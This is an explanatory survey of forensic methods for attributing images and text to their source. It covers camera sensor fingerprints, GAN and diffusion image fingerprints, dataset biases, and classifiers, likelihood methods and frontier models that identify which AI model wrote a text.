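The standard way to recover such a pattern comes from work on cameras. The pixels of a camera sensor differ slightly in size and material, so some always respond a little more strongly to light than others. In the model that Fridrich, in *Sensor Defects in Digital Image Forensic*, sets out, a photograph Y is roughly

Y = I + I × K + noise

Here I is the light that reaches the sensor and K is the sensor's fixed pattern of sensitivity, with the multiplication done pixel by pixel. The pattern is so weak that in an evenly grey picture it typically changes a pixel by less than one of the 256 brightness levels.

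To make it visible, the examiner first runs a denoising filter F, which estimates what the picture would look like without noise, and subtracts the result from the original. What remains is the residual:

W = Y − F(Y)

The residual still contains random noise and some leftover edges and texture from the scene. These differ from one photograph to the next, while K stays the same, so the examiner averages the residuals of several reference photographs from the suspect camera. Because K has more effect where there is more light, brighter pixels get more weight:

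K̂ = Σₖ Iₖ Wₖ / Σₖ Iₖ²

The result, K̂, is the camera's estimated fingerprint. According to Fridrich, as few as 20 ordinary photographs can be enough to estimate it, or about half as many if they show only sky. Poor reference pictures, such as dark or highly textured ones, leave more noise in the estimate, so the camera's own pictures match it less well.

Next, the examiner measures how well the residual of the questioned picture agrees with the fingerprint. For two patterns A and B, with averages Ā and B̄, the correlation is

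ρ = Σᵢ (Aᵢ − Ā)(Bᵢ − B̄) / (‖A − Ā‖ ‖B − B̄‖)

It is close to 0 for unrelated patterns and 1 for patterns that rise and fall together exactly. Somebody may have cropped the questioned picture, so the program slides one pattern over the other and calculates ρ for every shift s. It then compares the highest peak, at shift s*, with the background:

PCE = ρ(s*)² / average of ρ(s)² away from the peak

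Examiners commonly declare a match when the peak-to-correlation energy (PCE) is above 60, at which the peak is about 7.7 times as high as the typical correlation elsewhere. Fridrich reports that *Large scale test of sensor fingerprint camera identification* tested this threshold on 1,024,050 photographs from 6,896 cameras. The method missed 2.4 per cent of true matches and made a false match in 2.4 of every 100,000 comparisons.

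That is a low false positive rate, but it is much higher than the theory predicts. If the background were purely random, a peak that high would occur by chance in about one in 20 million comparisons, even with ten million shifts tried in each. One likely reason for the difference is that the estimated fingerprint contains more than K. A camera fills in missing colours by a fixed rule and usually compresses the file, and both steps leave regular patterns that other cameras of the same model share. These patterns are class characteristics, which interfere with identifying an individual sensor, so Fridrich subtracts the average of each row and column from the fingerprint to remove much of them. An AI generator has no sensor, so regular patterns from software are most of the evidence an examiner can find in its images.

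### The first GAN fingerprints

Marra, Gragnaniello and colleagues (2018), in *Do GANs leave artificial fingerprints?*, applied the camera procedure to GANs with one change. Since no light falls on a generator, they assumed that its pattern F is simply added to the picture, whatever the brightness. The residual of picture i is then the pattern plus random noise, and a plain average is enough to estimate it:

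Rᵢ = F + noiseᵢ

F̂ = (1/N) Σᵢ Rᵢ

Averaging N residuals reduces their random noise by a factor of √N, or about 23 for 512 residuals. The estimate from two reference pictures consisted mostly of leftover image content, while the estimate from 512 was a stable and nearly periodic texture. Correlation with this texture separated the pictures of two GANs, one that turned oranges into apples and one that drew kitchens, with AUROCs of 0.990 and 0.998.

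A larger test used 20 trained networks of three designs and two real cameras, with 488 questioned pictures from each. The program compared each picture with all 22 fingerprints and chose the best match. It was right 90.3 per cent of the time. Light JPEG compression of the GAN pictures, which discards fine detail, lowered this to 90.1 per cent. Pictures also correlated weakly with the fingerprints of other networks of the same design, as expected of a class characteristic. The program most often confused two settings of a face-editing GAN called StarGAN, which used the same network and so had few individual traces to distinguish them.

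Yu, Davis and Fritz (2018), in *Attributing Fake Images to GANs*, replaced the fixed procedure with a neural network that learned from labelled pictures which features to use. They collected 100,000 training pictures and 10,000 test pictures for each source. GANs had distinguishable fingerprints even when they differed only in their design, their training pictures or the random seed used in training. This suggests that a fingerprint can identify a particular training run. But the tests were closed-set, with small pictures and only a handful of candidates, and most examiners will now meet generators other than the GANs of 2018.

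### A camera threshold meets AI pictures

Klier and Baier (2026), in *Boon or Bane*, returned to the camera procedure to test whether the fingerprints of current generators and smartphones interfere with each other. They used 550 photographs from 22 smartphones and pictures they made with OpenAI's ChatGPT 5 and Adobe's Firefly Image 4, each at three resolutions. They estimated one fingerprint per generator and resolution from three pictures, leaving 51 ChatGPT and 99 Firefly pictures for testing.

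Klier and Baier first tested whether the noise in AI pictures is simply additive, in which case it should not depend on brightness. Noise and pixel brightness had an average correlation of about −0.5 in the AI pictures, and much the same in the smartphone photographs, so darker areas were noisier in both. They conclude that AI noise is not mainly additive and keep the camera formula. Their conclusion about the noise is well supported, but the case for keeping the formula is less clear, because in Fridrich's model the sensor pattern is stronger in bright areas, whereas they found more noise in dark ones.

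The table gives the median PCE of test pictures against the generators' fingerprints, for whole pictures and for 512 by 512 pixel squares cut from the centre. The usual threshold is 60.

| Test pictures | Firefly, whole | Firefly, cropped | ChatGPT 5, whole | ChatGPT 5, cropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same generator, same resolution | 60,605 | 3,414 | 549,325 | 85,060 |
| Same generator, other resolution | 32 | 23 | 34 | 22 |
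| The other generator | 52 | 22 | 28 | 22 |
| Smartphones | 34 | 22 | 36 | 22 |

When the questioned and reference pictures had the same resolution, the match was very strong, even with only three references. The procedure cannot show whether such a strong pattern is accidental or whether the provider added it deliberately. When the resolutions differed, pictures from the right generator scored no better than smartphone photographs. Klier and Baier point out that a generator makes a wide picture by starting from a grid of a different shape, not by cropping a square picture. An examiner who has only square references could therefore wrongly rule out the true source of a wide picture, and the low score would not reveal the mistake. If someone has resized the questioned picture, its current size may not show what size the references should be.

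False matches were also common. Smartphone photographs compared with the whole-picture AI fingerprints had a median score well below the threshold of 60, but a considerable number exceeded it. The results were worse when Klier and Baier compared the AI pictures with the fingerprints of the 22 smartphones, as an investigator might when trying to identify the phone that took a photograph. All the ChatGPT pictures exceeded the threshold for every phone, a false positive rate of 100 per cent. For Firefly, the rate was 61 per cent. They warn that someone could generate an illegal picture to incriminate another person, and that the standard test might then wrongly attribute it to that person's phone.

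The cause was a correlation peak in one corner. In the matches between AI pictures and AI fingerprints, the peak was always at the last pixel and was millions of times stronger than the surrounding area. Klier and Baier do not know what produces this peak. When they repeated the tests with the cropped squares, the false positive rate for AI pictures against smartphone fingerprints fell to zero for both generators, while true matches stayed far above 60. Cropping did not help with different resolutions.

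The test was small and used older phones, so the exact percentages may not hold for other devices. But a single fault in a generator caused a threshold that had worked on a million photographs to fail. An error rate measured on cameras may not apply to AI pictures, so an examiner has to measure it again on pictures from the kinds of source that might be involved.

### When a classifier learns the file

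The camera procedure uses only the residual, but a trained classifier can use any difference between its groups of training pictures, including differences unrelated to how the pictures were made. Photographs are usually JPEG files, for example, while people often save AI pictures as PNG, a format that discards no data. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) showed that detectors trained on GenImage, a popular collection of real and generated pictures, had partly learned to rely on differences in JPEG compression and picture size. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) reports an extreme case in one of its own test sets. The compression settings in the file header were the same for every real photograph and different for every AI picture, so a program could have separated the two groups perfectly from the header alone.

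A detector with this problem can still be highly accurate on such a collection, but the examiner can expose the problem by changing the compression. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) found that heavy JPEG compression seemed to make one method better at detecting AI pictures in GenImage. A real improvement is implausible, since compression destroys detail. The explanation was again that the real pictures were already JPEGs and the generated ones were not. According to *BIAS-ID* (2026), the verdict of a detector with this bias depends, in ordinary use, mostly on how strongly the picture was compressed.

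The remedy is to process all the pictures in the same way. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) does this by saving every picture in its dataset as a JPEG with identical settings. Subject matter can also mislead a classifier, for example if one group contains more portraits than the other. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) reduces this risk by testing on generated pictures made from automatic descriptions of the real ones, so that both groups show similar things.

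An attribution classifier may associate a generator with the subjects its users happened to request. In *PRISM*, Ricco, Onofri and colleagues (2025) used six generators to produce 150 images each for each of 40 prompts, and saved all 36,000 as PNG files of the same size. They tested the classifier on prompts that were not in the training set, so that recognising a subject would not help. Their method splits each image into bands of repeating patterns, from coarse to fine, and records the strength and alignment of each band. It identified the correct generator 92.0 per cent of the time. On four existing collections, accuracy ranged from 76.3 to 88.5 per cent.

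### Raw-Patch Attribution

*Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan, 2026) describes Raw-Patch Attribution, a fairly small classifier that has given the most accurate results so far on a large number of current generators. It cuts a picture into squares of 64 by 64 pixels, and a neural network with about six million parameters scores each square for every candidate generator. The program then averages the scores and picks the candidate with the highest average. It needs only the picture, not the prompt or any access to the generators.

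Livne and colleagues trained the classifier on 750 pictures per generator and tested it on 400 others. It was 98.9 per cent accurate on DRAGON, which contains pictures that 25 generators made from the same captions. It was 95.0 per cent accurate on OpenFake, which contains pictures of varied sizes and subjects from 27 generators, collected outside controlled conditions. The best of four earlier methods they tested reached 62.0 per cent on DRAGON and 57.3 per cent on OpenFake. Given only a single square, less than half a per cent of a typical picture, the classifier was 92 per cent accurate on DRAGON. In both collections, about 85 per cent of the errors were between generators in the same family or between neighbouring versions of Stable Diffusion, so wrong answers often still identified the right class.

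To prepare for everyday edits, they trained a second version partly on compressed, blurred or resized pictures. Its accuracy on untouched DRAGON pictures was slightly lower, at 98.0 per cent. Accuracy fell only gradually as they applied stronger JPEG compression, blurring, resizing and cropping, and was lowest under heavy blur. However, each training picture had at most one edit, while a picture that has passed through several apps may have many. The tests also did not include deliberate attempts to remove the fingerprint.

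Several experiments suggest that the classifier relies on fine local texture and makes little use of what the picture shows. When Livne and colleagues removed the coarse half of the detail, the original version still identified 46 per cent of the pictures. When they removed the fine half, it identified only 14 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for guessing. They also shuffled small blocks within each square. With blocks of 16 pixels, accuracy was still far above chance, although a person can no longer recognise any object.

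Their most direct test was to transplant the texture from one picture to another:

new picture = coarse detail of host + α × fine detail of donor

The donor was a generated picture, and the host was a real photograph, another generator's picture or a plain grey field. As α increased, the classifier named the donor's generator more often for all three kinds of host. Shuffling the donor's fine detail in blocks of 8 pixels weakened the effect but did not eliminate it. The fine detail can therefore cause the attribution, even on a grey field with no subject.

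The classifier trained on edited pictures used different evidence. It was still 83 per cent accurate without the fine half of the detail, but only 28 per cent accurate without the coarse half. JPEG compression and blur damage fine detail first, so training on edited pictures apparently pushed the classifier towards coarser texture, which lasts longer. A generator evidently leaves more than one usable trace, and the training pictures determine which one the examiner measures.

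It is unclear whether the fingerprint comes from the model itself or from how it was run. Each DRAGON generator ran with one fixed group of settings, and the settings behind the OpenFake pictures are unknown. Livne and colleagues acknowledge that some of the signal may come from choices such as the number of denoising steps. People may also have saved and shared the OpenFake pictures differently depending on the generator. The transplant test does not rule this out because it was done only on DRAGON.

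### A source that is not on the list

Raw-Patch Attribution has no category for real photographs, so like any closed-set program, it assigns them to a generator. It also misattributes pictures from generators not on its list, unless the examiner sets it to return "unknown" when its confidence is low.

Livne and colleagues tested this by training on 17 of the OpenFake generators and holding back the other 10, with five different random divisions. They set the confidence threshold so that the program still accepted 95 per cent of pictures from the generators it knew. How often it then rejected pictures from an unknown generator varied enormously:

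| Unknown generator | Pictures rejected as unknown |
|---|---|
| Imagen 4 | 99% |
| GPT Image 1 | 77% |
| SDXL | 41% |
| Grok 2 | 13% |
| DALL·E 3 | 3% |
| Midjourney 6 | 3% |

Midjourney 6 was hard to reject because Midjourney 7 was among the known generators. Fine-tuned versions of SDXL were also hard to reject when their relatives were on the list. But the program also gave confident wrong answers for 97 per cent of the DALL·E 3 pictures, even though the collection has no other member of the DALL·E family. High confidence is therefore poor evidence that the list is complete. The average AUROC of 0.90 across all the held-back generators obscures these failures, and an examiner cannot know in advance whether a missing generator will behave like Imagen 4 or like DALL·E 3.

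Once someone has identified a new generator, adding it to the program is comparatively easy. The program keeps the texture measurements it has already learned and retrains only the last layer, which turns them into scores. Livne and colleagues added the ten held-back generators, with their full sets of training pictures, in about two minutes. Accuracy was 85.1 per cent on the new generators and fell from 95.8 to 93.3 per cent on the original 17.

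The network is less reliable with fewer examples. When adapted to nine generators from GenImage, most of them unlike any it had seen before, it was right about half the time with one example picture from each generator and 72 per cent of the time with ten. Guessing would be right 11 per cent of the time. The ten-example result may be good enough to suggest a lead, but more than a quarter of the answers were wrong.

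### Attribution as retrieval

*Attribution as Retrieval* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) treats attribution as a search problem and does not use a fixed list of categories. Its method, LIDA, keeps a database with a few registered pictures from each generator. It finds the one most similar to the questioned picture and gives the questioned picture the same label. The examiner can look at the retrieved picture, which makes the basis of the answer easier to inspect than a classifier's scores.

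LIDA compares low-bit fingerprints. A computer stores the brightness of each colour in a pixel as a number from 0 to 255, written with eight binary digits, or bits:

x = 2⁷b₇ + 2⁶b₆ + … + 2b₁ + b₀

The high bits determine most of what a person sees, and the lowest three change the value by at most 7. LIDA keeps only these three. If any of them is 1 it sets the value to 255, and if all are 0 it sets the value to 0:

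fingerprint = 255 × sgn(4b₂ + 2b₁ + b₀)

The function sgn is 0 for zero and 1 for any positive number. A brightness of 168 is 10101000 in binary, so it becomes 0, while 173, or 10101101, becomes 255. LIDA therefore turns multiples of eight into 0 and all other values into 255. This hides most of the scene and leaves a speckled pattern in which differences between generators are easier to measure.

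A neural network then turns each pattern into a list of features for the search. Wang and colleagues first trained the network on low-bit versions of real photographs, then briefly adapted it with the registered pictures. To add a generator, the examiner registers one or a few of its pictures and can repeat the brief adaptation without retraining the network from scratch.

LIDA's accuracy was modest on GenImage, with eight generators and a category for real photographs. Its first result was correct for 40.4 per cent of pictures with one registered example per source and 54.0 per cent with ten. Livne and colleagues' method did better with the same numbers of examples, but the comparison is not exact because they relied on LIDA's published results. Grommelt and colleagues found format and size biases in GenImage, which may account for part of either method's score.

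Accuracy also varied widely between generators. With ten examples, LIDA recognised 98.5 per cent of pictures from BigGAN, the only GAN in the test, but 23.6 per cent from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 13.1 per cent from Wukong, another diffusion model. When Wang and colleagues merged six diffusion models into one category, overall accuracy rose to 88.7 per cent. The low bits were thus a much better guide to the type of generator than to the particular model.

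Being able to register a generator quickly helps only if someone knows the generator exists. Unless the examiner requires a minimum similarity for a match, an image from an unregistered generator will be wrongly attributed to a registered one.

### Comparing a set of pictures

An investigator often has several pictures that seem to come from one source, such as the posts of a single account. Chen and colleagues' method, LineagePrint, uses them together. It measures the features φ(x) of each picture with an existing AI-image detector, then applies a projection W that keeps only the differences that separate registered generators. The fingerprint of a set S of k pictures is

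f(S) = (1/k) Σₓ Wφ(x) − m

Here m is the average for a separate pool of generated pictures given the same compression, resizing or other processing as the questioned ones. Subtracting m removes processing effects that all the pictures share. LineagePrint then chooses the registered generator with the closest fingerprint, or reports an unknown source if none fits well enough.

Chen and colleagues tested the method with 12 registered generators and 29 others, under ten kinds of processing. With eight pictures per set, it separated known from unknown generators with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.63 for single pictures. At the chosen threshold, it flagged 66 per cent of the sets from unknown generators and wrongly flagged 2 per cent of those from known ones. But when the pool and the pictures used to set the threshold were unprocessed, the false alarm rate rose to 35 per cent. An examiner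 with pictures from a social network should therefore put the reference pictures through the same upload process.

Resolution mattered here, as it had for Klier and Baier. When Chen and colleagues ran SDXL at 512 pixels, none of its sets matched its registered fingerprint, and the results shifted towards the older versions of Stable Diffusion. Such an error would look like a plausible attribution to the wrong model. In a related test on two newer families, they registered the base models at the resolutions being tested, and the program then traced 182 of 192 sets from related models to the right base.

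LineagePrint also assumes that every picture in a set has the same source. One picture from another source in a set of eight made little difference, but two raised the false-alarm rate to about 26 per cent. If two people using different generators share the account, the examiner may conclude that the pictures came from a new model that does not exist.

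## Recovering and comparing traces in text

An examiner can subtract most of the scene from a digital picture and study what is left. Text can't be separated this way because the same words carry both the subject and the style. So the examiner looks for features that recur across many subjects, such as how often a model writes "however", and compares them with reference samples.

### What an examiner can measure

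Modarres and colleagues sort the measurable features into four groups:

- Layout covers length, paragraphs, headings, bullet points, punctuation marks and repeated phrases, 25 measures in all.
- Grammar covers the share of function words, the variety of the vocabulary, and sequences of up to three parts of speech. "The plan failed", for example, is an article, a noun and a verb.
- Word and character sequences are single words, pairs of words, and runs of three to five characters. The word "however" contains the runs "how", "owe" and "wev", so these sequences also pick up spelling and word endings.
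- Meaning is represented by an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that a neural network computes from the text. Texts with similar content get similar lists.

Plain counts of words would mostly reflect the words that everybody uses. Programs therefore give more weight to sequences that few texts contain. A common formula is

weight = (1 + log f) × log(N / d)

Here f is how often the sequence occurs in this text, N is the number of texts in the collection, and d is the number of those texts that contain it. With natural logarithms, a word that occurs once gets a weight of 4.6 if 10 texts in 1,000 contain it, and 0.1 if 900 do.

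The groups overlap, and embeddings in particular capture more than meaning. When Modarres and colleagues trimmed the ends of each text and removed its formatting, capitals and punctuation, embedding-based attribution became 15 percentage points less accurate, although most of the words were unchanged.

An examiner can compare a questioned text with possible sources in three main ways: train a classifier on measured features, calculate how probable the text is under a statistical model of each source, or ask a frontier model (one of the most capable current AI systems) to name the writer.

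### A classifier for eight families

A simple classifier, called logistic regression, gives each candidate k a score that is a weighted sum of the features x₁, x₂ and so on:

sₖ = bₖ + Σᵢ wₖᵢ xᵢ

The classifier then turns the scores into probabilities with the same formula that a language model uses for tokens. Training adjusts the weights w and the constants b until the right candidate tends to get the highest probability for the reference samples. If Claude uses many dashes, for instance, training raises the weight for dashes in Claude's score.

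Modarres and colleagues took one model from each of eight families: Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Gemma, DeepSeek, Claude, Gemini and GPT. Each model answered the same 799 prompts, most of them open-ended. The researchers trained the classifier on the answers to about four-fifths of the prompts and tested it on the rest, rotating which prompts were held out. They kept all the answers to a given prompt in the same set, so the classifier could not succeed by remembering what a model had written about a subject. Random guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time.

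The table shows accuracy for the original answers and for three altered versions. "Surface removed" means the researchers trimmed up to 15 words from each end of an answer and removed formatting, capitals, punctuation and emojis. For the paraphrases, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrote the whole answer.

| Features | Original | Surface removed | Paraphrased | Paraphrased, surface removed |
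|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | 52.4% | 25.6% | 48.1% | 23.1% |
| Grammar | 60.7% | 49.6% | 53.3% | 41.8% |
| Word and character sequences | 80.1% | 67.8% | 68.2% | 53.9% |
| Embedding | 66.0% | 50.9% | 57.8% | 41.9% |
| All four combined | 81.4% | 67.0% | 71.9% | 55.9% |

Word and character sequences accounted for nearly all the accuracy on the original answers, since adding the other three groups raised it by little more than a point. Layout is the easiest habit for a reader to notice, but it was the weakest evidence and lost about half its accuracy when the surface cues were removed. It survived the paraphrase well because GPT-4o mini was instructed to keep the broad arrangement of paragraphs and lists.

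Trimming only the openings and closings of answers reduced combined accuracy from 81.4 to 76.1 per cent, which suggests that some models start and finish answers in recognisable ways. But even after the text was fully paraphrased and stripped of surface cues, the classifier was right more than four times as often as guessing. Since hardly any of the original phrasing can have survived, part of the trace must lie in the answers' content and its order.

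The classifier's accuracy on that heavily altered text also depended on length. Modarres and colleagues took answers of at least 400 words and gave the classifier excerpts of different sizes. It was right about 22 per cent of the time with 50 words from the beginning or middle, about 27 per cent with 50 words from the end, and about 50 per cent with the full answer. An examiner who has only one paraphrased paragraph therefore has very little evidence of its source.

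A further test helps explain what gets in the way. For each prompt, the researchers averaged the embeddings of all eight models' answers and subtracted the average from each one:

e′ = e − ē

This removes what the answers share because they respond to the same request, and leaves how each model differs from the others. Accuracy with embeddings rose from 66.0 to 83.8 per cent on the original answers. Modarres and colleagues treat this as a diagnostic rather than a method for casework, because it requires every candidate model's answer to the same prompt. But an examiner who knew the prompt could give it to all the candidate models and do something similar.

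### Family traits and traits of one model

The classifier could tell the eight families apart, but each family was represented by only one model, so the features that identified Claude Haiku 4.5 might belong to all Claude models or to that version alone. Modarres and colleagues therefore also trained classifiers to tell apart two related models. The table shows some of the results with all four groups of features, where guessing would be right half the time. In the pairs marked "teacher and student", developers had trained the smaller model to imitate the larger one, a method called distillation.

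| Pair | Relation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B | Same generation, different sizes | 61.4% |
| Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B | Same generation, different sizes | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B | Same size, later release | 66.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 4 Maverick | Different generations | 72.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Minitron 4B | Teacher and student | 74.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 2 2B | Teacher and student | 77.9% |
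| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | Same generation, different sizes | 79.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 | Different products | 82.9% |
| Mistral Small 24B and Mistral Small 3.2 | Same size, later release | 94.4% |
| Mistral NeMo 12B and Minitron 8B | Teacher and student | 99.6% |

A score of 61 per cent on two candidates is much weaker than 81 per cent on eight. The scores can be roughly compared by how far each one gets from chance to a perfect score. The eight-family test covers 79 per cent of that distance, the test on two sizes of Llama 3.1 covers 23 per cent, and the test on the most distinct of the six Llama pairs covers 44 per cent. The real difference is probably larger, because choosing among eight candidates is harder than choosing between two.

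For Llama, most of what the classifier can recognise is a class characteristic. If two models are nearly indistinguishable, a classifier that can separate one from Claude will usually separate the other too. The individual characteristics also become unusable first. After the text was paraphrased and stripped of surface cues, accuracy on the six Llama pairs was only 55 to 60 per cent.

The two Mistral Small models show that this does not hold for every family. They are the same size and have nearly the same name, yet the classifier could tell them apart 94 per cent of the time. An examiner with reference samples from only one of them could easily conclude that a text by the other was not from Mistral. All three teacher–student pairs were also at least as easy to separate as the Llama pairs, so the training that makes a student evidently gives it writing habits that do not come from its teacher.

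To see how small a change in a model can become visible, the researchers fine-tuned two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, on mathematics problems. They used LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights W₀ alone and learns a compact correction ΔW to add to them. They could then apply the correction at any strength α between 0 and 1:

W = W₀ + α ΔW

Setting α = 0 gives the original model, and α = 1 gives the fully fine-tuned one. Across all strengths, a classifier using word and character sequences distinguished the altered Llama from the original 60 per cent of the time on average, and the altered Qwen 70 per cent. For neighbouring strengths, these figures fell to 52 and 57 per cent. A classifier can therefore sometimes detect fine-tuning without being able to identify which of several similar versions wrote the text.

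When a company runs the model and researchers can only send it requests, some of the apparent fingerprint may come from the company's software rather than the model. In this experiment, the researchers ran everything themselves and changed only the weights, so the differences must have come from the weights.

### New requests and new languages

An examiner rarely has reference samples written in response to the same kind of request as the questioned text. Modarres and colleagues had four sets of prompts, so they trained the eight-family classifier on three and tested it on the fourth, leaving out each set in turn. Average accuracy was 75.5 per cent, about six percentage points lower than when training included all four sets. Accuracy was 84.2 and 81.4 per cent on the two sets that came from the same collection, and 68.6 and 67.9 per cent on the two that came from elsewhere.

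The task mattered more than the collection. One of the sets contained 40 prompts for each of five tasks:

| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Argument or advice | 95.3% |
| Creative writing | 87.8% |
| Explanation | 84.7% |
| Combining four supplied notes | 39.4% |
| Rewriting a supplied passage | 35.9% |

As probability theory predicts, a text contains less evidence of which model produced it when the user supplies the content. Accuracy measured on essays and stories will therefore overstate accuracy on an edited letter, and rewriting is among the most common uses of these systems.

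The averages combine very different results for individual models. On the supplied notes, the classifier recognised all of Claude Haiku 4.5's texts and 90 per cent of Llama 4 Maverick's, but only 15 per cent of GPT-4.1's. The high figures call for some caution, because a classifier that names Claude whenever it is unsure would catch all of Claude's texts but also wrongly attribute many others to it.

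Fingerprints also exist in other languages. The researchers translated the prompts into Persian and Chinese and repeated the test within each language. Word and character sequences alone gave an accuracy of 87.0 per cent in Persian and 83.8 per cent in Chinese, both higher than in English.

Classifiers trained on one language did poorly on another. Sequences of letters are useless across different scripts, so the researchers left them out and combined the other three groups. A classifier trained on English was right 39.0 per cent of the time on Chinese, and one trained on Persian was right 19.7 per cent of the time on English, not far above guessing. Average accuracy over all six combinations of training and test language was 33.4 per cent. Subtracting the average embedding for each prompt raised it to 53.0 per cent, so the models' output seems to have some patterns of content that carry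 over between languages. An examiner with a Persian text therefore needs Persian reference samples.

### Comparing likelihoods

A classifier learns whatever differences separate its groups of training texts, and some of those differences may disappear with the next version of a model. An examiner can instead estimate how each source writes and then compare how likely each was to have produced the questioned text. This is the ideal examiner's likelihood comparison, except that a real examiner usually has to estimate the probabilities.

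*Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces ATLAS, a method that builds a stand-in for each source. It starts from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, and learns a small set of adjustments for each of five families: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama. The Claude adjustments, for example, make Qwen better at predicting the next token in Claude's texts. The adjustments are not trained to tell the families apart. To attribute a text, ATLAS runs it through the model five times, once with each set of adjustments, and records the probability of every token.

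The obvious next step would be to multiply the probabilities for each family and choose the highest product. ATLAS instead limits how much any one token can count. For family k and token xₜ, it compares the probability under k with the probability under every family j, and cuts off each ratio at 1:

rₖ(t) = Πⱼ min{1, pₖ(xₜ) / pⱼ(xₜ)}

All the probabilities depend on the earlier tokens. The family that gives the token the highest probability scores 1, and the others score less, but never below 0. ATLAS also calculates milder versions of these scores, in which the ratios are closer to 1, and averages all the scores over the whole text. It attributes the text to the family with the highest average.

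Suppose there are two candidates, A and B, and a text of 20 tokens. Nineteen tokens are each 1.1 times as probable under A, and the last one, perhaps an unusual name, is 1,000 times as probable under B. Multiplying the ratios favours B by about 160 to 1. But with the cut-off, A's average is 0.95 and B's is 0.91, so A scores higher.

A cut-off on extreme ratios can help because the probabilities are only estimates, and an extreme ratio on one token may well be an error in the estimate. With the true probabilities, the cut-off would be a mistake, because no rule beats the product of the ratios. In a test with a smaller training set, the cut-off raised accuracy on later versions of the models from 78.2 to 82.8 per cent. When the versions stayed the same, it changed accuracy by less than one point.

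For the main test, Ko and colleagues trained ATLAS on text from one version of each model family, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The texts were news articles, encyclopedia entries, research abstracts and product reviews of roughly 90 to 220 words. They then tested it on new kinds of text (patent abstracts and forum questions), on text from three later versions of each family, or on both changes at once. With five candidates, guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time.

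| Test texts | ATLAS | Best of nine other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Same kinds of text, same versions | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| New kinds of text, same versions | 98.0% | 95.3% |
| Same kinds of text, later versions | 84.3% | 72.0% |
| New kinds of text, later versions | 74.3% | 65.3% |

In the first row, the methods all score high, with little difference between them. ATLAS's score fell by less than two points when the subject was new, but by 15 when the model version was new. New versions are harder to avoid, since companies release new models every few months and an examiner's reference samples soon go out of date.

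The test with later versions provides good evidence, which the eight-family experiment lacked, that class characteristics exist and outlast a change of version. ATLAS had never seen a text by Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.4, so it could recognise their families only by features that those models share with their predecessors, and it did so with 84.3 per cent accuracy. It was still wrong about one time in six, and one time in four when the kind of text changed as well. ATLAS identifies only the family, so even its correct answers do not show which version wrote the text.

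ATLAS reached 99.7 per cent under easier conditions than the classifier that reached 81.4 per cent, so the gap does not show that ATLAS is much better. ATLAS had about 30,000 training texts per family and five candidates. The other classifier had about 640 texts per model and eight candidates, and was used on answers of any length to all sorts of requests. ATLAS's results with less training data are a fairer sign of its strength. Trained on only 1,000 texts per family, it was still right 80.1 per cent of the time on later versions and 67.2 per cent when the kind of text changed too.

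Ko and colleagues also tested ATLAS on an existing collection of texts from seven smaller open models. After training on news articles, it attributed essays correctly 95.7 per cent of the time, against 62.2 per cent for the best competing method. Accuracy was only 41.9 per cent when the models had revised or continued something a person had written, though guessing would give 14.3 per cent. Much of the AI-assisted writing that reaches an examiner probably mixes human and machine text in this way.

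### Asking a frontier model to name the writer

Both methods described above need reference samples from every candidate. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave a frontier model a single text and asked it to name the developer, family and exact version of the model that wrote it. The frontier model had no list of candidates, no examples and no web access, so it could rely only on what it had learned about other models' writing during training.

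The test texts came from 34 models made by 11 AI labs. Each model wrote up to 25 each of short stories, news articles and opinion pieces. The 2,542 texts had a median length of about 1,400 tokens. Five frontier models then acted as detectors. The table shows how often each detector named the right lab, the right family (such as Claude Opus) and the exact model (such as Claude Opus 5.5). The first two columns of figures split the lab results into two groups: Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other eight labs.

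| Detector | Lab, three largest | Lab, other eight | Lab, all 11 | Family | Exact model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 59.9% | 41.0% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 49.7% | 31.6% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 44.8% | 27.9% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 22.6% | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% | 11.1% | 3.1% | 0.0% |

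The best three detectors identified the correct lab for roughly 98 per cent or more of the texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. No detector did so for more than 35 per cent of the texts from other labs. GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash answered "OpenAI" or "Anthropic" for nearly every text, so not all current models can identify the source lab.

Accuracy fell sharply from lab to family to exact model. Much of the drop from family to exact model is related to release dates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the exact model for 64 per cent of the texts by three models released before mid-2025, but for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. It usually named an older model from the same lab instead. A detector cannot name a version it has no information about, though it can still recognise the lab's style. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, identified the labs behind two models released after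 it, so the class characteristic survived the change of version, as it did with ATLAS.

The 35 per cent figure is an average of very different results. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the lab behind 93 per cent of the texts by Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and 92 per cent of those by Mistral Large 3. It never recognised the lab behind Kimi K3, Moonshot's later model, and almost always answered "Claude". This error is consistent with reports that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on Claude's output.

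Unlike the trained classifier, Claude Opus 5.5 did almost as well in other languages as in English. On opinion pieces, it named the right lab 47.4 per cent of the time across seven other languages and 49.1 per cent of the time in English. A frontier model has presumably been trained on AI-generated text in all of these languages, whereas the classifier was trained on samples in only one.

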